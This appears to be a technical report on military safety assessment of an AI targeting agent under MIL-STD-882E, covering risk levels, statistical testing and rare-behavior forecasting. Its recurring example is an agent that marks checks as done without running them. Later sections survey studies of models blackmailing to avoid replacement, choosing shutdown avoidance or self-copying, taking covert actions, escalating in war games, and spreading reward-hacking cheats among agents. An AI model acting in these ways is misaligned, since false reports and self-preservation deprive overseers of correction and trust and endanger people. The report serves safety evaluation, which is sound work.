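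An assurance case can combine all this evidence into a structured argument that a system is trustworthy enough to use in particular circumstances. Jin (2025) proposes a claims-based framework for the Pentagon, meant to get effective AI into service quickly without overlooking critical risks. The brigade's main claim might be that no falsely marked nomination will lead to a strike. A supporting claim about the ordinary log-checking software could rest on code analysis, and one about the model on a count of false marks. The supplier's system card would add only weak support.

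The military has no common threshold for such evidence. Courtney, writing in April 2026, found that each service decides which statistical methods and sample sizes are good enough, and that a model certified by one service is not presumed acceptable to another. There are also no binding standards for data cards, the documents that describe a dataset. The defense authorization act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to develop a department-wide framework for assessing models, including performance standards and testing procedures.

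Even a persuasive assurance case wouldn't satisfy MIL-STD-882E on its own. Unless the military department formally approves an alternative, the program still has to do the listed tasks or record that it hasn't done them.

### When the work is incomplete

Suppose the brigade's program finishes the requirements analysis, the analysis of the surrounding system and all the testing, but gets only a summary of the model's training and can't analyze the parameters. Because the index is 1, the program has to record the software's contribution to risk as High. The program manager must then document a decision either to pay for the missing tasks or to prepare a formal risk assessment for acceptance of the High risk.

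If the software is ordinary, the manager can choose to pay more engineers to read the code. Money might buy better access to a language model supplier's records, but nobody knows how to do the code analysis on the model itself. The manager can then only seek acceptance of the risk, redesign the system or give up the function.

The rule depends on the missing work, not on the agent's behavior. The entry would be High whether the agent had made 2,000 false marks in 100,000 realistic tests or none. If enough independent safeguards changed the index to 2, the incomplete design analysis would make the entry Serious.

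A High entry in the tracking system may look crude, but it keeps a gap in the evidence visible. Nagy and Sivapragasam list the people with a stake in the safety of their fictional delivery robots. The safety engineer knows that the AI matters to safety but has no tools for the required tasks. The service member who uses the system assumes it is safe and doesn't know that the required rigor is missing. The program manager is under pressure to meet a military requirement and accepts the risk. The High entry would at least put the engineer's concern on record.

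The Pentagon's push for speed could weaken this protection. The January 2026 memorandum that called for new models within 30 days also ordered the creation of a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive requirements that don't come from statute. MIL-STD-882E isn't a law, so the board might be able to waive its tasks if they slowed a program too much, leaving the program without the evidence those tasks would have produced.

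### From finished tasks to a risk level

After a program finishes its tasks, it still has to interpret the results. Appendix B gives example criteria for a defect in the software's design or implementation. For mishaps rated Catastrophic or Critical, the criteria mostly depend on how many independent interlocks (mechanisms that block a dangerous action until some condition is met) or human actions could still prevent the mishap after the defect occurs.

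| Risk level | What still stands between the defect and the mishap |
|---|---|
| High | Nothing, or no working independent interlock |
| Serious | One independent interlock or human action |
| Medium | Two independent interlocks or human actions |
| Low | Three independent interlocks or human actions, where the software only influences the mishap |

With the officer as the only safeguard, High is the better rating for the risk of a false mark, because the officer relies on the mark. The risk would be Serious if the officer's approval counted as an independent action. If the brigade added the log-checking software and the forward observer, two independent safeguards would remain against a building whose occupants had changed, and the risk would be Medium. The brigade would have to count the independent safeguards again for each hazardous condition.

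Like the software criticality index, these criteria don't include a rate. An analyst can therefore use them without a probability, but a supplier can't improve the rating by making the behavior rarer.

The defect is in the design of the targeting system, which lets an unsupported mark reach the officer. That is the best answer to a supplier who objects that a model has no "defect" if its program runs exactly as written. The criteria in Appendix B cover only the software's contribution, so an analyst shouldn't copy a Low rating from them into the overall rating of a Catastrophic hazard.

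### The Navy's fourteen tasks

The most detailed attempt to adapt the level-of-rigor tasks comes from the Navy. Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems*, sets out fourteen tasks across five stages: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code, and test and evaluation. A CDRL is the list of documents that a contract obliges a supplier to deliver. The tasks fall into four rough groups:

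- **Justification (tasks 1 to 3).** Developers decide whether a function counts as AI, explain why ordinary code wouldn't do the job as well, and justify the function's autonomy.
- **Training data (tasks 4 to 7).** They answer questions about good practice, rank the attributes that the algorithm should use to recognize each class of object, and check whether the data match the mission.
- **Measurement (tasks 8 to 12).** They set test data aside before any developer uses it, plan for missing data, and measure errors with standard statistics.
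- **Hazards and development (tasks 13 and 14).** They record a hazard analysis of the subsystem and review how they developed the algorithm.

A program chooses among five levels of confidence. The highest uses all fourteen tasks at all five stages. The second drops the code stage, the third also drops algorithm design, and the fourth also drops architecture. As the index goes from 1 to 4, MIL-STD-882E removes its own analyses in the same order.

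The main difference is in the code stage, where Nagy recommends six tasks. Three examine the training data, one measures accuracy, and the others are the hazard analysis and the development review. None requires interpreting the parameters, so a program could finish the stage. But these tasks are a good substitute only if the training data and the accuracy scores reveal the behavior that could cause harm.

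In an accompanying paper with the same title, Nagy describes the two-year, Navy-funded project behind the tasks. The team mocked up the development of the delivery robots and their route planner, using simulated training data with five classes and 17 attributes. Nagy calls confidence in the training data the "Achilles heel" of anyone buying an AI system. The remedies depend on the buyer being able to inspect the data or specify its contents, which is realistic for a custom-built image recognizer. The brigade could do this only for extra training it commissioned itself. A language model also has no short list of classes with attributes to rank.

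Some of the tasks would still help the brigade. In the second, Nagy asks why anyone would use machine learning if a simple rule could produce every output. Setting the "verified" mark needs only such a rule, so developers who asked this at the start would probably not have given the job to the model. The third task requires developers to document whether a person or ordinary software could act as a guard. The ninth covers missing data, so testers would withhold the drone's picture, which is when the agent is most likely to make a false mark.

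### Accurate answers and skipped checks

Most of the measurement tasks would miss the disposition, however, because they compare the system's answers with the truth. One of them produces a confusion matrix, a table of how often a system mistakes each class for another. Suppose the agent processes 1,000 test nominations and marks all of them as verified, but skips the picture in 20. The target is valid in 19 of those 20 cases and in all the others. A confusion matrix for targets would show one error, or 99.9 percent accuracy. Comparing the marks with the logs would reveal 20 false marks, or 2 percent.

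The same test can produce both figures. To get the second, engineers have to compare the agent's claim with what it did, as well as checking whether its answer is correct. They could keep Nagy's format and make a matrix of checks run or skipped against nominations marked or unmarked. But someone would first have to identify false claims as a hazard, and none of the fourteen task titles would prompt that.

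The Navy's aviation command also focuses on success, describing confidence in an AI system in terms of how likely it is to succeed at critical tasks (NAVAIR, 2021). The agent in the example would look excellent by that standard, since it is right 999 times in 1,000.

The Army's plans are broader but less complete. Schumeg (2022), in *Armaments Center Analysis of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Impacts*, concluded that the level of rigor needs adapting to how developers build AI, and planned to define a level of autonomy, a criticality index and matching tasks. Schumeg lists behavior that seems to change and adapt as a safety challenge, which is close to dispositions, but doesn't propose a specific test for it.

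The Army's Aviation and Missile Command has begun to revise its software safety policy, AMCOM Regulation 385-17. Mutuel reported in 2024 that the revision would adapt several parts of the process to AI, including how to set the level of rigor and assess problem reports. A false mark discovered in service could enter the process as a problem report. But most of the safety concerns Mutuel lists for an AI system's life cycle involve data, training coverage and validation, and none is specifically about a model's tendencies.

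The Air Force has addressed AI through airworthiness, its process for certifying that aircraft are safe to fly. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) gives program offices an idea of how they will have to tailor certification when AI supports a safety-critical function. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) noted that current rules often lack standard terms for testing AI systems, and sometimes have no terms at all.

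### The draft of 882F

A new edition of the standard could have brought these efforts together. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes a draft of 882F that the Air Force Materiel Command wrote in January 2021. The draft's cover letter called the guidance in 882E "woefully lacking" on AI and machine learning, and pointed out that safety analysts had long assumed software was deterministic, always responding to the same input in the same way.

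The draft brought AI into the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors. It was also meant to include an Artificial Intelligence Criticality Index, apparently a counterpart to the software criticality index, but the index and the categories behind it were unfinished. The level of rigor for AI also still needed development, so the draft did not specify what the brigade should do in place of a code analysis.

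In February 2021, within weeks of the draft, Pentagon standardization officials decided to set up a working group to consider whether to revise 882E. Federal agencies must use industry standards where that is lawful and practical, so the group first looked for one that could replace 882E. Hales recounts that it identified 31 candidates and found only one worth a full evaluation. The group rejected that standard in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and wasn't contractually binding.

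The group began looking for gaps in 882E in May 2023 and expected to need two or three months. That August, according to Green, the possible updates included level-of-rigor tasks for AI and a plan for managing safety data. DeLuca and Vega reported that by October 2024 the group had identified 62 gaps and scheduled six meetings to review them. It was still preparing to ask standards bodies whether they could write or revise a standard for the Pentagon. The Air Force would publish 882F only if the group recommended a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approved it. Some changes might then have to wait for the next edition, 882G.

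Indirect but consistent evidence indicates that 882F still hasn't appeared as of December 2026. The Department of the Air Force cited 882E in May, and the newest entry in the document history on GlobalSpec's catalog page, *Standard Practice for System Safety* (1996), dates from September 2023. Software reviews continue in the meantime. In *Developing a Software System for the Department of War*, presented in August, Mutuel (2026) taught developers what to expect from the services' joint software safety panel, alongside presenters from the Navy and the Air Force.

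Military safety engineers know about dispositions. Green's presentation borrows an example from AI research in which a robot cleans an office. Green asks how to stop the robot from gaming its reward, and how to make it respect goals that are impractical to check often during training. The second problem closely resembles that of the grader who couldn't see whether the convoy agent had looked up a bridge. But Green presents both as questions for designers, and the known contents of the draft include no task for answering them.

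The brigade can require more analysis and testing without waiting for a new edition, because the tasks for each index are a minimum. Its contract could oblige the supplier or the integrator to run propensity tests on realistic nominations, report the number of false marks under each condition, and repeat the work for every release. This requires only the ability to query the model and read the system's logs, which even the customer of a closed model can have.

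## Turning test results into a probability level

A propensity test of the targeting agent gives a count of false marks, but the hazard record uses a letter for the probability level. The program has to turn the count into a rate per nomination, then into an expected number of mishaps, and then find the letter for that number in a table. Appendix A of MIL-STD-882E provides such a table as guidance.

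| Probability level | Probability of a mishap over the chosen exposure |
|---|---|
| A Frequent | 0.1 or more |
| B Probable | 0.01 to under 0.1 |
| C Occasional | 0.001 to under 0.01 |
| D Remote | 0.000001 to under 0.001 |
| E Improbable | Under 0.000001 |

### The exposure behind the letter

For these bands, the Department of Defense defines frequency as the number of mishaps, actual or expected, during a specified exposure. The exposure can be the life of one item, a number of missile firings, flight hours, miles driven or years of service. The letters have no definite meaning until a program chooses one. A probability of 0.005 falls in the Occasional band, but if that is the probability per nomination, the invented command post would kill the wrong people about 91 times a year.

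Real accident data show the same effect. Smith's 2012 briefing on the standard uses the example of the military's mine-resistant trucks, about 20,000 of which were deployed. In just under five years, 21 rollovers killed 32 Americans. Smith rated the hazard Occasional, using the verbal description for a fleet. The hazard is also Occasional under the numerical bands if the exposure is one truck over that period, because 21 in 20,000 is just over 0.001. If the exposure is the whole fleet over one year, the rate is about four fatal rollovers, which is far into Frequent.

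The US Air Force's *Airworthiness (AW) Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2017) fixes the exposure at one flying hour or one sortie. It also adjusts the probability bands to match, so that Frequent starts at 0.001 and Occasional runs from 0.00001 to 0.0001. But a rate per hour doesn't account for how many hours the aircraft will fly. In the bulletin's example, a hazard destroys an aircraft once in 100,000 flying hours. A test program that flies 100 hours has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing an aircraft, while a fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year can expect to lose one a year. Both get the same probability level, so the Air Force also requires a statement of expected future losses.

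Exposure should be measured by counting the events that create the danger. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that flight-control failures are most likely at takeoff and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour. The targeting agent is dangerous each time it sends the officer a form, so the natural measure is a rate per nomination, multiplied by the number of nominations in the period the program is rating.

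### Why a rate is worth seeking

The numerical bands are optional partly because the Department of Defense distrusted them. According to Smith, a study the department sponsored found that requiring numbers could lead to wrong conclusions and a false sense of certainty. Under the standard, "appropriate and representative" data are still generally preferable to verbal judgment where such data exist. The department assumed that they mostly wouldn't exist for software.

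Some engineers think the standard abandons numerical probabilities for software too early. Hegna (2019), in *Software Safety Demonstration and Indemnification*, objects that it measures hardware risk and software risk in units that can't be compared. Hegna, a retired safety engineer who calls the work "non-scholarly advocacy", proposes random tests that support a stated level of statistical confidence. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is more moderate, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a project that only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

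A language model is better suited to this kind of testing than most of the software the standard was written for. The targeting agent takes in text and pictures, which a simulator can supply, and the program can run a thousand copies of it at once. Ordinary software can score the results by comparing each mark with the logs, so nobody has to judge whether the target was real. At a hypothetical 10 cents per simulated nomination, 3,000 nominations would cost $300.

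### What a clean run of trials proves

If the engineers run those 3,000 nominations and find no false marks, the true rate could still be above zero, because a rare event can easily fail to occur during a test. The engineers need to work out how high the rate could be before a clean run became implausible.

If the agent makes a false mark with probability *p* on each nomination, a single trial is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent trials are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent bound is the value of *p* that would leave a clean run only a 5 percent chance:

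(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, to one decimal place. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.001. If the agent's real rate were higher than 0.001, fewer than one in twenty tests of 3,000 trials would come out clean. The probability that the rate is below 0.001 also depends on what the analyst believed before the test, so a clean result doesn't by itself make that probability 95 percent.

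The fault tree uses two invented factors, 1/100 for an officer missing the false mark and 1/20 for a wrongful death. Multiplying 0.001 by both gives 1 mishap in 2 million nominations, or about 0.009 mishaps a year at 18,250 nominations a year. The probability level is C, so the risk assessment code is 1C and the risk is High.

Before the test, the analysis assumed the agent was certain to make false marks, which gave a code of 1A and an expected nine or so mishaps a year. The $300 test lowered that estimate by a factor of 1,000, but the risk level is still High because a Catastrophic mishap is rated High at probability levels A, B and C.

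Changing the exposure, on the other hand, can change everything. Each row below rests on the same 3,000 clean trials.

| Exposure | Expected mishaps, at most | Code | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nomination | 0.0000005 | 1E | Medium |
| One command post for a month | 0.0008 | 1D | Serious |
| One command post for a year | 0.009 | 1C | High |
| One command post for ten years | 0.09 | 1B | High |
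| Thirty command posts for a year | 0.27 | 1A | High |

A program manager could get a lower rating by picking a shorter exposure, without improving anything. The standard offers some protection by requiring the program to document its numerical definitions of probability, and a note to the table adds that the program should define the fleet size. Fixing the exposure before anyone sees the test results would be safer still. For a model that one supplier updates everywhere at once, a year of operation across all the command posts seems the most honest choice.

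### How many trials a better letter takes

For one command post over one year, about 270 clean trials move the agent's contribution out of level A, and about 2,700 move it out of level B. Reaching level D, where the risk falls to Serious, takes about 27,000 trials, and reaching level E, where it falls to Medium, takes about 27 million. The step from D to E is so large because level D covers a thousandfold range of probabilities, while B and C each cover a tenfold range. At 10 cents a trial, level D would cost $2,700 and level E $2.7 million, so a program that spent $1 million would still only reach level D.

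Those figures count only the agent's false marks. In the fault tree, database outages alone lead to about 0.0009 mishaps a year, so false marks can add very little before the total reaches level D's limit of 0.001. Getting the whole hazard to level D would take about 310,000 clean trials of the agent or a more reliable database, and testing the agent could not get it to level E, however many trials the program ran.

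The officer's miss rate matters even more. The bound on the agent's rate comes from a test, but the officer's miss rate of 1 in 100 is a guess. If the officer instead missed 1 false mark in 12, the rate at which West Point cadets switched to an AI's wrong answers, the 3,000 clean trials would support a bound of 0.08 mishaps a year, which is level B. With a trusting officer who missed 9 in 10, the bound would be 0.8, which is level A. A program that ran 27,000 trials on the agent and none on its officers would have done better to spend the money on testing the officers.

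Engineers already make this kind of calculation for weapons. In one of Smith's examples, 577 trials without a failure give an upper bound of 0.0052 (3/577) on the probability of failure. Smith multiplies this by the failure rate in a simulation, 125 in 500,000 runs, and gets 1.3 in a million, which is Remote. About 170 more trials without a failure would have lowered the result to Improbable. The multiplication is valid only if the two numbers describe separate steps and the second number is the probability of failure once the first step has happened.

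If a test of 3,000 trials produced one false mark instead of none, the bound would rise from 0.001 to about 0.0016. The agent in the earlier examples, which skips 1 check in 50, would make about 60 false marks. At that rate, the expected number of mishaps for a single post is 0.18 a year, which is level A, and the program would have test evidence for assigning that level.

The assumption in the derivation that a program could most easily overlook is that the runs are independent. Suppose the engineers wrote only 30 scenarios and ran each 100 times. If the agent's behavior depends mostly on the situation, 3,000 clean runs would sample only 30 situations. In the worst case, where each situation either always or never produces a false mark, the bound is about 3/30, or 0.1.

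### The classic limits on reliability testing

Two papers from 1993 explain why safety engineers gave up on proving very low failure rates by testing. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), uses the same model of independent trials with a constant chance of failure. It considers a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion 10-hour missions, or about once every 10 billion hours on average. Running one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and with 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

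Such requirements are less extravagant than they sound. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours prompted their 1993 paper. In that paper, they calculate that even at this failure rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure.

Engineers also fix the failures they find, so the failure rate should fall as testing goes on. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the falling failure rate of each of six programs and extended it to the one-in-a-billion target. Finding the last bug that had to be fixed would alone have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

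Littlewood and Strigini explain that later repairs help less because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that cause rarer ones. When engineers tested one command and control system, their total testing time by the 40th failure was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. By the 130th failure, it was 70 times the average. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule that out is another long run without failures.

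For the targeting agent, this last warning is perhaps the most important. A supplier that retrains the model to remove false marks may change other behavior, so the count of clean trials should return to zero with every release. The same applies if the brigade rewrites the agent's instructions after a bad result. Rewriting and retesting until a run comes out clean would be worse, because a test at 95 percent confidence passes a model whose failure rate is right at the limit about once in twenty tries by luck.

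Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently. The expected test time depends on how many inputs the system handles in a mission and how long each one takes to test. If each test takes a tenth of a second and the target is their one in a billion, a system that receives 10 inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, while one that receives one input a day needs 1.3 years. They thought the exception had little practical use, because flight controls receive inputs frequently and because testers often need longer to judge an answer than the program needs to produce it.

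Engineers can test the targeting agent quickly, however, because software does the judging. In service the agent handles about two nominations an hour, but if a trial took one minute and 1,000 copies ran at once, 27 million trials would take about 19 days.

Finding 27 million different nominations that resemble real ones is a much bigger obstacle. The command post would need 1,500 years to produce that many. A simulator could generate them in days, but the result would then describe how the agent behaves in a simulated war, not necessarily in a real one.

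Multiplying two models' failure rates gives the rate at which both fail together only if the models fail independently. Suppose the agent and a separate auditing model each passed 3,000 trials, so that a program puts each one's failure rate at no more than about 1 in 1,000. The program might then multiply these limits and claim that both fail together at most once in a million nominations. Butler and Finelli reject the equivalent claim for software versions that separate teams write to the same specification, because experiments can't establish independence at such low rates. To check the claim directly, the brigade would still have to test the pair together about 3 million times.

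### Forecasting from the worst test cases

A clean trial throws away information. If the agent had a 1 percent chance of making a false mark on one nomination and a one-in-a-billion chance on another, a single try at each would almost certainly look the same. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this hidden difference to predict behavior that never occurred in a test. Their method has five steps:

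1. **Measure each query's elicitation probability.** This is the chance that the model's answer to one fixed query shows the behavior. Testers can sample many answers and count, or in some cases read the probability directly from the model's calculations.
2. **Find the extreme quantiles.** The top 1-in-*n* quantile is the elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. It is a rough guide to the worst query among *n*.
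3. **Convert the probabilities to scores.** The score for a probability *p* is −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
4. **Fit a straight line.** For a broad class of distributions, extreme value theory (the statistics of maximums) predicts that, among high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls in a nearly straight line. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test.
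5. **Extend the line.** They read off the score for the much larger number of queries expected in use, and convert it back to a probability.

In an invented example, 1,000 test nominations from the targeting agent give an elicitation probability of 0.1 percent for the worst nomination in 100 and 1 percent for the worst in 1,000. The values of −ln *p* are 6.9 and 4.6, so making the set ten times larger divides the value by 1.5. Extending the line to 10,000 nominations divides it by 1.5 again, to 3.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 5 percent for the worst nomination. Extending it to 100,000 gives about 13 percent, and thirty command posts would exceed that many nominations in about ten weeks.

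The fault tree uses the average rate over all nominations, so the forecast for the worst nomination can't go directly into it. The forecast can still show when a few bad situations might account for most of that average. If 1 nomination in 10,000 always produced a false mark, those cases alone would use nearly all of the allowance for level D, and 3,000 single trials would miss them about three times in four. Jones and colleagues also use the fitted line to forecast how many queries exceed a chosen elicitation probability, and how likely the behavior is to appear at least once in a given number of queries.

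Jones and colleagues tested the method on choices that would matter in a military agent. They had a model write 100,000 sets of instructions, each giving an assistant a job and a personality, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions under those instructions. One option in each question was a misaligned action, such as gaining power, avoiding a shutdown or copying Claude's parameters elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that Claude picked that option. They used 100 to 1,000 sets of instructions to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 sets.

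The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A simpler method, which fits a standard bell-shaped curve to all the scores rather than a line to the top ten, was off by 0.12. The forecasts are more useful when no instructions in the test had made the model prefer the bad option, meaning that its probability never rose above 0.5. In those cases the forecasts had a fairly small advantage, with an error of 0.14 against 0.18 for the simpler method.

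Forecasts of how *often* instructions would push the model over 0.5 were off by a factor of about eleven on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. Levels B and C each span only a factor of ten, so an elevenfold error is enough to put a hazard in the wrong level. Averaging the forecasts from many different test sets cut the error by about half.

The method did less well on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, where the probabilities were mostly tiny. Across all its settings, the forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The forecast was too low in 34 percent of cases, which is the more serious kind of error for a safety engineer.

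Most of those experiments used probabilities read directly from the model. The brigade would probably have to sample answers instead, since a false mark can take many forms and a supplier may not reveal the probabilities. Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with sampling on Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawing at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5. At 100 runs each, testing 1,000 nominations would take 100,000 runs, though testers could stop early on nominations clearly outside the worst ten.

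The forecast can cover larger deployments than the 3/*n* bound with fewer tested situations, but it lacks the bound's guarantee. It assumes that the ten highest scores lie on a line and that the line continues, whereas the bound assumes nothing about how elicitation probabilities vary across situations. If the agent made false marks whenever an order used one rare code word, and no test nomination contained that word, the ten highest scores would not reflect this behavior. Jones and colleagues checked the method only up to deployments about a thousand times larger than the test, and they list uncertainty estimates among the remaining improvements. A program could reasonably use the bound to assign the letter and treat a steep line as a reason to test more before relying on it.

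### Rare outputs from a single request

More recent work focuses on the randomness in a model's answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models whose developers had trained them to refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6 percent of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74 percent of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest model by this measure, the rate rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

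More sampling also changed how the models compared. Qwen2.5-7B matched Llama-3.1-8B when each request was sampled once, but after all the samples, Llama had given harmful answers to more of the requests. A brigade that chose between two suppliers after one try per scenario might pick the worse one.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an established technique for estimating how often rare events happen. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a pattern to its internal activity that makes bad answers more common. They then sample from the copy and weight each answer by how much less (or more) likely the original model was to give it. Suppose an altered targeting agent made false marks in half of its samples, and the original was 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The estimated rate for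 the original would be 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

The technique's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The technique worked not only for harmful requests but also for the tendencies to agree with the user (sycophancy) and to make things up (hallucination). Testers need access to the model's internal activity and exact probabilities, so the brigade couldn't test a closed model this way by itself, but the supplier could run the procedure on its behalf.

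Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, which is a problem for any test that uses a small set of fixed scenarios. A brigade might measure the false-mark rate very precisely for an order in one officer's style but learn little about the rate for an order from another officer. Angell and colleagues found that estimates for many requests, extended with extreme value theory, can still predict the average and worst risk on requests outside the test. Varying the scenarios therefore deserves at least as much of the budget as adding runs.

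### The assumption behind every number

All of these methods need test inputs that resemble those in the field. The 3/*n* bound applies to the mix of nominations from which the engineers drew their trials. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases that are statistically representative of operational use, and add that a program's reliability can vary considerably between users. In 1993 they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and say they did not study what happens when the distribution shifts.

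A change in operating conditions can raise the probability level for the targeting agent's habit of skipping slow checks. Suppose the drone was far away in 600 of the 3,000 clean trials, the same 20 percent as in the field. If enemy air defenses then pushed the drone back so that it was far away half the time, the tests would support only a weaker bound, because relatively few of them covered the distant case. For that case alone, the bound is 3/600, or 0.005. The bound for the new mix is half of that, 0.0025, which raises the expected number of mishaps to about 0.023 a year and the level from C to B.

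The engineers can make that correction only because they know that distance matters and recorded it for each trial. A program can prepare by logging everything that might affect the agent, such as conversation length, the wording of the order and time pressure, and by testing slow and awkward cases more often than they occur in practice. The program still can't correct for a condition that nobody thought to vary, or for a model that behaves better because it has recognized the test.

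## What tests and incidents show, and whether the rates carry over

Before the brigade runs its own trials, its analyst can look at published tests, suppliers' system cards, studies of real use and incident reports. None of these measures how often a targeting agent marks a check as done without running it, though some measure similar behavior. The rates of bad behavior they report range from nearly every trial to fewer than one response in 500,000. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the sources counted and how they chose the situations, so the analyst has to determine what each rate measures before entering it in a hazard record.

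### Tests that provoke the behavior

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as measuring both a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm and how severe that harm would be. A score that combines the two can't be used for the probability field, so the analyst needs the underlying count.

The best-known counts come from *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic. The researchers had 16 models from several developers act as an email agent at an invented company, able to send messages without approval. In the main experiment, they instructed the model to promote American interests. Emails revealed that the company was changing course, that an executive planned to replace the model that day with one that had the opposite goal, and that the executive was having an affair. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail looked like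 the only way to protect the goal. For example, the emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody could reach the board in time.

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 percent, GPT-4o in 15 percent and Llama 4 Maverick in none. Each figure is the share of 100 runs of a single prompt. In the forecasting method described earlier, this is an elicitation probability for one query, and it does not measure how often a model would meet such a situation at work. The researchers had seen no such behavior in real deployments.

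The rates varied widely with the details of the test. No model misbehaved when it faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals, but either one alone could be enough. Direct orders not to misbehave often failed. Llama did not blackmail the executive in any of 100 runs, which by the 3/*n* rule put its rate below about 3 percent. That bound was valid only for the exact wording of the test, and after a small addition to the prompt, Llama blackmailed the executive in 12 percent of runs.

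These models are now old. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic believes the behavior came from internet text about hostile AI and that newer models no longer have it. But a 2026 follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog describes agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript, which are all much closer to a false mark than blackmail is. An analyst who treated a clean blackmail test as evidence about false marks would be relying on the fix for a different problem.

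Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, worked with OpenAI in 2025 to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that matters to a task. The training made covert actions much rarer in the tests but did not eliminate them. This rate is also a share of test runs, in scenarios that gave the model some reason to act covertly, so it doesn't translate into a number of covert actions per working day.

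War games are closer to military use. Researchers have had language models play the leaders of invented countries and choose each turn from a menu that runs from talks to nuclear attack. Models have escalated in these games, sometimes abruptly and sometimes as far as using nuclear weapons. But the escalation rate depends on whether one counts games or turns. A model with a 1 percent chance of ordering a first strike on each turn would strike first in about 10 percent of 10-turn games and about 40 percent of 50-turn games. A menu with few ways to back down could also raise the rate.

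The targeting agent fills in forms and doesn't choose a country's strategy, so a rate from a war game shouldn't go in its record. The games are more useful for identifying hazards. If the brigade ever asked a model how to respond to shelling from across a border, the hazard list should include "a plan that escalates more than the commander intends" from the start.

### Agents that see a teammate cheat

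The blackmail experiments tested one agent at a time. A command post might run several that can read one another's work, and the presence of other agents can change a model's behavior more than most changes in wording. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each task was a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test, or it could cheat, against its instructions, by writing code to get past the test.

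When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. When the record contained only honest work, 4 percent cheated. When it contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too. A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three OpenAI models.

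| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44 percent in the first row is much higher than the 7 percent for agents working alone, probably because the team instructions included a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With an empty record, agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included that sentence, while team agents cheated in 4 of 68 when theirs left it out. The sentence didn't permit cheating, and a brigade could easily write something similar, such as "nominations marked as verified go straight to the officer", without expecting it to affect anything.

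To test how far cheating could spread from a single agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one agent in each that always cheated. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbors, without labels. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Over three further rounds, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent, but only to 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings.

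In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but this did not stop other agents from copying them. Fifty-nine of the 172 agents that saw the cheats in the record also cheated.

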